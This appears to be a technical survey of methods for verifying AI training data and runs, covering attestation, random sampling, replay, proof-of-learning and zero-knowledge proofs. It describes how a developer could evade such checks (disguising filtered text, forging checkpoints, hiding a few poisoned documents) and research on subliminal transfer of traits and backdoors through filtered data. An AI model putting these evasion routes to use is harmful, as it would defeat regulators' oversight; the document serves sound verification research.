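A regulator who holds the root hash of a corpus, a matching multiset hash and a complete log still doesn't know whether the corpus contains medical records, pirated novels or instructions for making a nerve agent. To learn about the content without receiving the data, the regulator needs evidence from a program that has read the same committed data.

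PAL\*M defines two such operations. For preprocessing, the machine signs the hashes of the dataset before and after a program processes it. For a distribution check, it signs the dataset's hash together with a computed statistic, such as the frequency of certain words. As with ExclaveFL's sanitisation task, the verifier must then find the same dataset hash in the training evidence.

Tokenising and packing also change the data, so these steps need their own records. Otherwise, a developer could disguise forbidden text with a simple letter substitution, run the filter, and have the loader reverse the substitution as a supposed augmentation. The filter would find nothing, even though it had processed exactly the committed files. A reviewer therefore has to read all the code between the filter and the model. Spoczynski and colleagues link such stages by including the Merkle root from one pipeline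 in the tree for the next.

As with ExclaveFL's toxicity classifier, the verifier also needs to know how much the filter misses. Suppose that 150,000 of the corpus's 15 billion documents contain dangerous biology, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of them. The machine can sign an accurate statement that the classifier processed every document and that the trainer used only those it passed, but the model will still train on 1,500 dangerous documents. The verifier can conclude only that this classifier, at this threshold, flagged nothing in the training set. To conclude more, someone has to measure the classifier's errors on examples that the developer didn't choose.

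A commitment can carry labels as well as text. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each leaf of the Merkle tree contains a hash of the example together with its source, its licence and a digest of how the developer preprocessed it. The trainer can then prove that it kept to a quota for each category in every pass over the data:

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

In this formula, eₜ marks the records used at step t, M assigns the records to categories, and γ holds the limits. A developer could use it to show that no more than 10,000 examples in each pass came from a particular source. But if the developer has labelled a pirated novel as public domain, the proof will count it as public domain. Detecting the false label requires outside evidence, such as the certificates that Laminator accepts.

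A developer can also have a distribution checked privately without a TEE. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes two methods and a combination of them. In the first, the developer splits its data into two shares and sends them to separate servers, which compute on the shares together. The second is a test that infers the distributional property from the model's weights. Duddu and colleagues object that the two-server method requires retraining the model for each verification, which rules it out for large models.

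Inspectors can also examine a sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) presents a protocol for drawing random items from a committed set, so that the developer can't steer inspectors towards clean records. If 1 percent of the records break a rule, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one record in a million breaks it, inspectors need a sample of about 3 million for the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better for checking a claim such as "most of this corpus is licensed" than a claim that something is entirely absent. The protocol covers only the committed items, so inspectors can't use it to find out whether the developer left something out of the commitment.

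### Subliminal learning

All these checks assume that whatever could shape the model is visible in the text. But Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it with variations:

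1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

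The student model sometimes prefers the same animal as the teacher model, even though the student's training data contained no words. An attestation from a measured filter could correctly show that every record consisted of numbers, and a person who inspected the records would agree.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student chose wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but only 12.9 percent when the test had none, compared with 8.9 percent before fine-tuning. Lists of numbers may therefore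 pose little risk to a developer who trains all of a model's weights.

Other work from 2026 gives more reason to take the problem seriously. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour passed between AI agents through records of their actions, even after a filter had sanitised the records. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to learned abilities and backdoors. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that generating more data can strengthen a hidden trait, although developers usually expect more data to average such traits out.

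For text written by a model, a verifier needs to know which model wrote it as well as what it contains. The runtime record should therefore include hashes of the teacher's weights and its instructions. In the animal experiment, the trait came entirely from the instruction, so a record of the weights alone would identify an ordinary, harmless model. With both, an auditor can run the teacher under the same instructions and test its behaviour.

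Knowing the teacher also makes the data easier to screen. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets that still passed on a bias after a filter had removed every explicit reference to it. They looked for the topic of the bias by comparing the average meaning of the answers with that of clean answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the method scored 0.83 when they knew which model the attacker had used as the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't.

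## Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Most of the evidence described so far comes from the developer's machine and depends on a chip that the developer may be able to attack. A verifier can avoid relying on this hardware by repeating part of the training on its own computer. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and a series of checkpoints. The verifier loads one checkpoint, runs the declared steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

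Replay tests the objective as well as the data. In the earlier example, runs B and C read the same records with different masks, so a list of records could not distinguish them. A verifier who replayed a step of run C using run B's mask would compute a different gradient and get different weights.

### Proof-of-Learning

The idea began as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, reasoned that the real trainer has the intermediate checkpoints, whereas a thief has only the final weights. Their verifier starts from checkpoint wₜ, computes the next update from the declared data and settings, and accepts the step if

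‖w′ₜ₊₁ − wₜ₊₁‖ < δ

where w′ₜ₊₁ is the verifier's result and wₜ₊₁ is the developer's. The tolerance δ is necessary because two honest computers rarely get exactly the same numbers. Jia and colleagues set it about a hundred times smaller than the average distance between two models trained separately on the same data.

To save storage and computation, the developer saves only every k-th checkpoint, and the verifier repeats only the one or two largest updates in each pass over the data. But language models are often trained with about one pass over most of their data, so this rule could select just one or two steps from an entire run. Researchers later produced transcripts that passed the checks without honest training.

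Proof-of-Learning also assumes that a cheater wants to spend less than the honest trainer did. A developer hiding part of its training data has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to keep that data hidden.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed the harder problem of a developer who lies about the dataset. They call a protocol a Proof-of-Training-Data if, with high probability, the verifier accepts a true transcript and rejects any transcript that names a different dataset, whatever feasible method the developer used to produce it. They can't prove that their own protocol meets the rejection requirement, so they tested it against a list of attacks.

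The protocol first takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes every record and computes a seed:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Public random-number generators then turn the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the records. Changing one letter of one document changes both. The developer doesn't know the initial weights until the records are final, so they can't tailor the records to push those weights in a chosen direction. A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes of the records without seeing the records.

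The seed also helps detect a secret stage before the first record, which signed runtime records can't reveal. If the first checkpoint matches the seed, the run did not start from an earlier model. However, the developer can train with several values of r and release the model it likes best. Choi and colleagues deliberately allow this so that developers can run more than one experiment.

Next, the verifier checks whether each checkpoint came from the data listed for it. A model briefly overfits to what it has just read, so its loss on those records is lower than on similar records it has never seen. The verifier measures this for a record d and weights W as

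M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

and then computes how much M rose during the segment:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

For an honest transcript, M is on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model read the data. To check the order, the verifier finds the median ΔM across all the training data and counts how many sampled records from the segment exceed it. If the claimed order were no better than a random one, about half would exceed it. The probability of 600 or more out of 1,000 doing so by chance would be less than one in a billion.

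The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose 10 percent of held-out records fall below a certain value of ΔM, but only 1 percent of the records the model trained on do. Skipped records behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped half the segment, the share of its records below that value would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. Dividing this share by 10% gives an upper bound of 55 percent, close to the true figure of 50. If the developer skipped nothing, the bound would be 10 percent.

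Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose makers had published the exact data order. The overfitting was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

| What the developer does | What the verifier looks for | What could escape |
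|---|---|---|
| Chooses convenient starting weights or data order | A mismatch with the seed | The best of several honest runs |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | No sign of overfitting to the segment's data | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Joins two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no trace of data from before the join | Combinations of several attacks |
| Skips declared data | Records that behave like held-out ones | Amounts below the bound |
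| Adds undeclared data | Weights that move unusually far in one segment | Small additions in a few segments |

Added data is the hardest to catch because the verifier can't measure the loss on a document it doesn't know about. In the GPT-2 tests, the weights moved noticeably further when a segment contained 50 percent more data of the same kind, or 5 percent more data of a different kind (code from GitHub). The verifier retrains any segment whose weights moved unusually far, and also a few chosen at random, in case the developer added data to every segment and none stands out.

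These tests take little compute. The verifier samples 1 percent of the records in each segment and needs four sets of losses for them. If computing a loss takes a third as much compute as training on the same record, the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3 percent of the compute used in the original run. Retraining segments takes additional compute.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), since either may involve very little data. It could also miss small direct edits to the weights, and might miss changes that the developer masks with a false learning rate. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on data that don't exist until the run creates them. The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, though the developer could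 supply them on a secure cluster and disclose only hashes elsewhere.

### Forged training records

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general way to distinguish honest records from forged ones. They divide existing schemes into those that retrain segments and those that only check whether the checkpoints have plausible statistics. They report that researchers had broken the first kind and nobody had fixed the weakness, and they present their own successful attack on the second.

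Their analysis covers two types of forgery. In one, the training algorithm steers the weights towards a known model almost regardless of the data. The data and the checkpoints then reveal less about each other than they would in an honest run:

I( data ; honest checkpoints ) > I( data ; forged checkpoints )

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the other type, the forger makes up data that don't resemble real data.

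Both types of forgery leave checkpoints from which it is hard to reconstruct realistic data. The proposed verifier therefore generates synthetic data that would move the model from one checkpoint to a later one, without requesting the training set. It then trains new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy on a small set of real test examples. If several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose checkpoints lead to the highest accuracy. In tests on standard models and datasets, the scheme withstood the forgeries that had defeated earlier schemes.

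This method is better suited to deciding between rival claims, as a patent office does, than to regulating AI. A regulator usually deals with one developer and no competing claim. It also wants to know whether the declared dataset is the true one, but the method never examines the declared dataset. A developer could train on a corpus, leave some documents out of its declaration, and still have genuine checkpoints.

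### Why two honest runs differ

A tolerance like δ lets a dishonest developer hide small changes. Removing it would require two computers to produce identical weights, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this even with the same data, code and seed.

Rounding is the main reason a repeated run can produce different weights. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Going from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and GPUs with different numbers of processing units split it differently. Autotuning can change the split even on identical machines. The small differences grow over many steps because each step starts from the weights the last one produced.

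Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on repeated runs with one type of GPU, but not across three types, even with PyTorch's deterministic settings on. To fix this, they compute at a higher precision than the final weights need and round after every layer. Rounding removes most differences, but not when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, one GPU may compute 1.244999 and round it to 1.24, while another computes 1.245001 and rounds it to 1.25.

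The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded each value near a boundary up or down, and writes "ignore" for every other value. An auditor who gets 1.245001 sees "down" in the log and also rounds to 1.24. With this log, the auditor got exactly the same weights as the trainer for every pair of GPU types, both when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2.

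Both parties then hash their checkpoints into Merkle trees and compare the roots. If the roots differ, the parties work down the trees to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues call the scheme "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. One honest auditor is enough to catch a false run, but that auditor has to repeat the entire run.

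The prototype made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a log for the 6.4 trillion tokens in Marin's run would take about 225 petabytes, and Marin's model is far larger than GPT-2. Almost all of this storage would be wasted, since the auditor needed to correct only about 20 values per step. Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which values those will be, and they leave training across many machines to future work.

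A dishonest trainer could falsify the log to choose between slightly different models, but not to add data, because every permitted choice still follows from the declared data and settings. The resulting models also differed much less than models trained on the same data in different orders.

### Exact replay in 2026

By 2026, researchers had a simpler approach to exact replay, at least for inference. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that a verifier needs to know only the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size and how the developer divided the work between GPUs, rather than have a log of every rounding. Software can then repeat the additions in the original order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small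 language model, with an emulator that is not yet optimised for speed.

There is less evidence for training. X's exact replay, described in the previous section, used a single GPU. Gensyn announces in *Verde Verification System In Production* that its verification system is in use, and lists training and fine-tuning among the tasks that customers may want to verify. This vendor's account doesn't establish that anyone has exactly replayed a large training run.

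An exact match can fail in many more places in a large run. The data loader, every kernel and the library that adds up gradients from different machines must all work the same way each time, and an update to any of them can change the last digits of the results. Marin switched processor types at step 21,010, so a verifier would need to reproduce the arithmetic of both types. Determinism also slows training, and the next section gives measured slowdowns.

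### How many steps to repeat

Suppose that a run has a million steps, that the developer altered 100 of them, and that exact replay catches every altered step it covers. If the verifier checks n steps at random, the probability of finding at least one altered step is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

With 1,000 checks this is about 9.5 percent. To reach 95 percent, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks, or 3 percent of the run.

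As with sampled records, random checks work best against large-scale cheating. If the developer altered one step in a thousand, 3,000 checks would give the same 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered step, however long the run was. Cankaya points out that the work needed to bound the *share* of false reports therefore doesn't grow with the amount of computing.

But a developer may not need to alter a fixed share of the run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a small number of documents can change a model's behaviour, and that this number hardly grows with the size of the model or its corpus. If altering 100 steps is enough in a run of ten million, the verifier needs about 300,000 checks for the same 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

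The documents may take up fewer than 100 steps. Each batch in most of Marin's run held 8,192 sequences, so a hundred short documents would fit into one of its 192,000 steps. For a 95 percent chance of replaying that step, the verifier would have to repeat 95 percent of the run. This calculation doesn't show whether the documents would have the same effect if the model trained on them all in one step.

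The choice of steps is also limited by which checkpoints were saved, because the verifier needs the weights and the optimiser's state from just before a step to repeat it. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 384 gigabytes. Saving one at every step of Marin's run would take 74 petabytes, while saving one every 1,000 steps would take 74 terabytes.

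With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a run of a million steps has 1,000 segments. If the 100 altered steps are scattered at random, they affect about 95 segments, and a verifier who repeats 30 segments chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected segment. This takes as much computation as repeating 30,000 single steps. If the developer puts all the altered steps in one segment, the chance falls to 3 percent. The memorisation tests could help by identifying suspicious segments, but a hundred extra documents may be too few for the tests to detect.

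### Network taps with re-execution

A transcript covers only the work that the developer declares, and the developer could write it after the run. Cankaya's design addresses both problems by recording what passes through the data centre's network. It is meant for states that distrust each other, so it doesn't rely on TEEs or on any chip that both sides must trust.

1. Simple devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and the prover keeps the traffic itself.
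2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
3. The prover, the verifier and a third party each run a separate computer there. Each repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded traffic.
4. A short verdict leaves the room only if all three computers agree.

The prover can check that the taps send only correct hashes, because a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives it a copy of everything they send. The computers that do the heavy arithmetic never receive the answer that the prover claimed, so a compromised one can't repeat it. Inspectors still have to guard the site and check the cabling, and the design can't detect an undeclared data centre.

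In inference, a group of a few hundred processors can work on its own, and the text going in and out is a small part of its traffic. The weights stay the same, so the verifier can repeat any request without repeating the others. In training, processors across the whole cluster exchange gradients at every step, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample its fastest internal links. The verifier would also need a checkpoint for every step it wanted to repeat. In reply to a comment on the draft, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

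The design relies on deterrence. A state considering cheating has to weigh what it would gain against the probability of detection multiplied by the damage from exposure. Even a 9.5 percent chance of detection could be enough to deter it if exposure would end a treaty. But a random hardware error or a bug in the checking software may also cause a mismatch, and a state that is caught can blame one of these. Cankaya would have the two sides test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. The draft leaves the details of that procedure open.

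### Replay with an attested launch

An attested launch makes replay easier by identifying the exact compiler, libraries and training code that the verifier needs. If the trainer also signs the hash of each checkpoint during the run, the developer can't write a different transcript later to fit the final weights. The verifier should choose which segments to repeat only after receiving those hashes, so that the developer can't prepare just those segments.

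Signed records also cover the steps that nobody repeats. If the hardware is genuine and the code is sound, these records can expose a single undeclared batch that replaying randomly chosen steps would almost certainly miss.

Evidence from replay doesn't depend on the developer's chip. Even a developer with a stolen signing key can't make the declared data produce the wrong checkpoint on the verifier's computer. To avoid detection, it would have to confine the false records to a few steps and hope that the verifier didn't choose them. Together, replay and attestation give good evidence against a large undeclared dataset even if the developer has broken the attestation hardware, but the verifier still depends mainly on that hardware for evidence against a few dozen undeclared documents.

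Replay can also reveal that someone altered the training program in memory after launch. The exception is an alteration made by a malicious checkpoint that exploits a bug in the trainer, because a verifier who loads the same checkpoint into the same software may trigger the same bug and get a perfect match. The verifier can reduce this risk by loading checkpoints with its own code and using the developer's software only for the arithmetic.

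## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who replays part of a training run needs the data, the code and the weights, even if they never leave a guarded room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep the data and weights to itself. It would publish a commitment to its dataset and another to its final weights, and then prove that

committed weights = Train( committed data, public procedure, seed )

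The procedure covers the starting weights, architecture, loss, optimiser and settings. Written out in full, the claim is that the developer knows a dataset D, weights θ and random strings r and r′ for which

c₁ = H( r ‖ D ), c₂ = H( r′ ‖ θ ) and θ = Train( D, P, s )

Anyone can see the commitments c₁ and c₂, the procedure P and the seed s.

A zero-knowledge proof of training offers three guarantees. Completeness means a developer who followed the procedure can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means a developer making a false claim has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts, even if it owns the computer and has rewritten all the software. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true.

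Many systems also aim for succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check however long the computation took. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only succinct. Such a proof can still establish that the training was done correctly, but it may leak information about the data.

### One gradient step as a proof

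Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. A training step might, for example, include computing the output of a layer with two inputs, x = (3, 5), and two weights, w = (2, 4), which is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The prover can convince the verifier that this output is correct using the sumcheck protocol, shown here with the small prime 101.

The prover first draws a straight line through each pair of numbers, so that t = 0 gives the first number and t = 1 gives the second:

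x(t) = 3 + 2t, w(t) = 2 + 2t

1. The prover sends the product of the two lines, g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The verifier picks a random t, say 10, and computes g(10) = 506, which leaves 1 after division by 101.
4. The verifier checks that x(10) × w(10) also leaves 1. It does, because 23 × 22 = 506.

A prover who claimed the output was 27 would have to send a different quadratic in step 1. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the random choice of t would expose the lie in at least 99 of 101 cases. Real systems use primes of about 255 bits, which makes the chance of escaping detection negligible.

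The verifier can't compute x(10) or w(10) without seeing the data and weights. The prover therefore uses a polynomial commitment, which fixes a table of numbers and lets the prover prove the value at a single point without revealing the table.

Longer lists take more rounds, each of which halves the list. A list of 16,384 numbers takes 14 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. A product of two matrices, Y = XW, reduces to one sum of this kind at a random position (a, b):

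Y(a, b) = Σₖ X(a, k) W(k, b)

The verifier can thus check a matrix with millions of entries by reading a few dozen numbers and checking the commitments. The prover's work still grows with the size of the matrices.

The step must also compute gradients. If the correct output in the example was 25, the error is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the weights is the error times the inputs, or (3, 5). For a full layer, the backward pass needs two more matrix products, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient to send to the layer below. The prover uses sumcheck to prove both.

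With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are (1.7, 3.5). Whole numbers modulo a prime can't represent these directly, so the system uses fixed-point numbers, multiplying every value by a fixed scale and rounding to a whole number. With a scale of 10, the new weights become 17 and 35. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses 14 binary digits after the point, which is a scale of 16,384. A learning rate of 0.0003 then rounds to 5/16,384, which is about 1.7 percent too high. A GPU normally trains with floating-point numbers and rounds differently, so a fixed-point proof covers a slightly different computation.

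Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a language model also uses exponentials, and its optimiser uses square roots. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every input and output in its computation appears together in the table. It combines each pair into a single number and proves that

Σᵢ 1 / (β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ / (β + tⱼ)

where sᵢ are the pairs in the computation, tⱼ are the rows of the table, mⱼ is the number of times the computation uses row j, and β is a random number from the verifier. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, have the verifier rebuild the table, because a prover who supplied its own could substitute a different function. This prevents a trick like the one in which two lines of Python replaced the loss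 function.

Each step's proof includes hashes of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. A recursive proof then establishes that the proofs of two consecutive steps are valid and that the second step started from the weights and optimiser state the first produced. Repeatedly combining proofs in pairs this way reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds. The prover has to produce every proof, although the verifier checks only the last one.

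### What researchers have proved

Garg and colleagues (2023) built the first practical proofs of training, for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. Kaizen (2024) proves gradient descent with backpropagation for deep networks. In ZKAudit (2024), as in Kaizen, the work of proving grows with the number of training iterations. Confidential-DPproof (2024) covers training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one record. VeriLoRA (2026) handles much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning.

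Most of the performance figures below come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues. The figure for VeriLoRA comes from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit |
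| Confidential-DPproof | Private training of a logistic regression | 41,000 | About 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One iteration on the image classifier MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One iteration on the image classifier VGG-11 | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes, plus 3.6 to commit |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on the language model OPT-13B | 13 billion, nearly all frozen | About 250 seconds |
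| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on an unnamed model | Not stated | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, as claimed |

Marin's run had 192,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, one machine would need more than five years to prove that many steps, even for a model about three thousand times smaller than Marin's. Many machines could share the work because each step has its own proof, but the total computation would be the same.

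LoRA saves work because the proof needs weight gradients and optimiser updates only for the small addition. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. The proof still has to cover the forward pass through the whole model. Even at VeriLoRA's speed, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days. The proof also starts from an existing model, so it establishes nothing about that model's training.

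The figures in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* look much better, but they are hard to rely on. The experiment description omits the base model and its size, so the time per step can't be compared with VeriLoRA's. Some numbers are also inconsistent. One pass over 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, yet the paper gives figures for combining 10,000 step proofs into a proof for one pass.

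The rounding tolerance may also be too loose. An updated weight passes the check if it is within the tolerance of the exact value, and the default tolerance is at least 0.003. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. If the learning rate were 0.0003 and the tolerance applied to the weights themselves, as the formula suggests, a developer could replace the honest update with one several times as large in the opposite direction and still pass the check. The proof would then guarantee very little about training, even if its cryptography were sound.

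### Proving a model's loss instead of its training

In October 2026 Liang and colleagues avoided the cost of proving training by leaving the training steps out. Their system, zkLLMPoT, works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses an objective, such as the loss on each token, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the finished weights θ.
3. The auditor chooses a set of test sequences S.
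4. The trainer runs the committed model on S and proves that the result is v = L( f(θ, S) ), where f is the model's forward pass and L is the objective.
5. The auditor checks the proof and confirms that v is in the range.

The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the test sequences, so it can't tune the model to them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof covers a single forward pass.

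Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They timed each type of operation separately on an A100 GPU, using synthetic inputs of 512 tokens, and added up the results. They interpolated some of the timings at larger sizes. The 131 seconds is therefore an estimate for the operations they covered, and nobody has timed a complete proof at that size.

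It also leaves out the time to commit to the weights, which is 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. The trainer commits only once per model. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second.

The system could support useful claims about a model's behaviour. In the earlier example, the model from run A answered the dangerous question 1 percent of the time and the model from run B 99 percent. The loss on the dangerous answer would be about 4.6 for run A's model and 0.01 for run B's, so an auditor could tell them apart without receiving either model's weights.

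But the equation for v contains the weights and test sequences, not the training data, so any two training runs that ended with the same weights would allow the same proof, whatever data they used. A company that had stolen the weights could also produce it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof, unlike Garg's, does not establish that the model came from a declared algorithm and dataset.

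A low loss can suggest what kind of text a model has learned from. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who saw a similar difference could reasonably suspect biomedical training, but couldn't tell whether the developer had used licensed journals, pirated ones or text from another model. Liang and colleagues also suggest using a low loss on a particular document as a sign that the model memorised it, which is a form of membership inference, the subject of the next section.

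### Sampling the steps and checking the GPU's own arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the training steps in the proof but check only a sample of them. Their design is for pretraining dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It uses three sources of evidence.

First, the trainer publishes a commitment before training begins:

h = H( H(spec) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(w₀) )

R is a Merkle root, w₀ is the starting weights, and *spec* is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. The description can stay secret because the auditor needs only its hash.

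Second, the GPUs hash six tensors in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output, and the trainer publishes the roots in a hash chain. Third, a device on the cables between machines hashes the traffic, much as in Cankaya's design. Without this outside check, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. An attested network card could hash the traffic at first, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it weaker than a device the auditor owns.

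The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the hash chain. The seed determines which steps and values to check. The trainer then repeats those steps on its GPUs and passes the intermediate values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program and proves that it ran correctly.

This program checks the floating-point operations that the GPU performed, so there is no fixed-point copy of the model. It can't use sumcheck, which assumes that the order of additions doesn't matter, because floating-point rounding makes the result depend on that order. It recomputes a random sample of the entries in each matrix, adding the numbers in the same order as the GPU. If it samples 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the matrix is about 10⁻²⁰. A change to a single entry would almost certainly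 escape this check.

The design has three types of proof:

- **Genesis proof.** The auditor picks random records from the committed dataset before the run begins. The trainer performs one full step on them, starting from w₀, and proves that it followed the description.
- **Step proof.** The auditor picks a step and some of its values during the run or afterwards. The trainer proves that these agree with the published hashes, the description and the network traffic.
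- **Ex-ante attestation.** The trainer commits to a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step proof then carries a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

The secret description also fixes the order of the data, so a batch containing undeclared records will not match the dataset's root. If the trainer secretly doubled its data, seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of detecting it. If it added 10 percent more data, the same chance would require 49 checks. But as with replay, a few hundred extra documents in a large corpus would probably go undetected.

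### Measured and projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the whole system. They measured the slowdown from deterministic training, which the trainer needs to reproduce the committed values exactly. They estimated most of the remaining overhead for a run the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a $100 million budget.

| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training, 2,048-token sequences | 1.6% more time | Measured on Llama 7B with eight H100 GPUs |
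| Deterministic training, 4,096-token sequences | 3.9% more time | Measured, same set-up |
| Deterministic training, 8,192-token sequences | 8.2% more time | Measured, same set-up |
| Hashing with the current GPU program | 1.6–3.3% | Reported, but still to be validated in realistic training |
| Hashing with an optimised program | 0.5–1.5% | Projected |
| Total overhead for the trainer | About 2–10% | Projected |
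| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, 14,000 dollars | Projected |
| Working proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The total of 2 to 10 percent assumes the optimised hashing program. With the current one, it would be about 3 to 12 percent. Most of the slowdown from determinism comes from the backward pass of attention, and this slowdown grows with sequence length.

The measurements also leave out tensor parallelism, in which the GPUs inside one machine split each layer and add up their partial results. The only settings that made this addition deterministic for large transfers cut the bandwidth by 64 or 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better setting could make each step take 6 to 10 percent longer, though they argue that much of the delay may overlap with other work. They propose writing a faster program for the addition.

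Proofs are a separate expense. The suggested mix of checks costs about $326,000, a third of a percent of the budget, but it covers only ten of the 100,000 steps in full. One security calculation for the design assumes a sample of 1,000 steps. Proving those in full would cost $14 million, more than the projected total for everything else. Proving the entire run would cost $1.4 billion.

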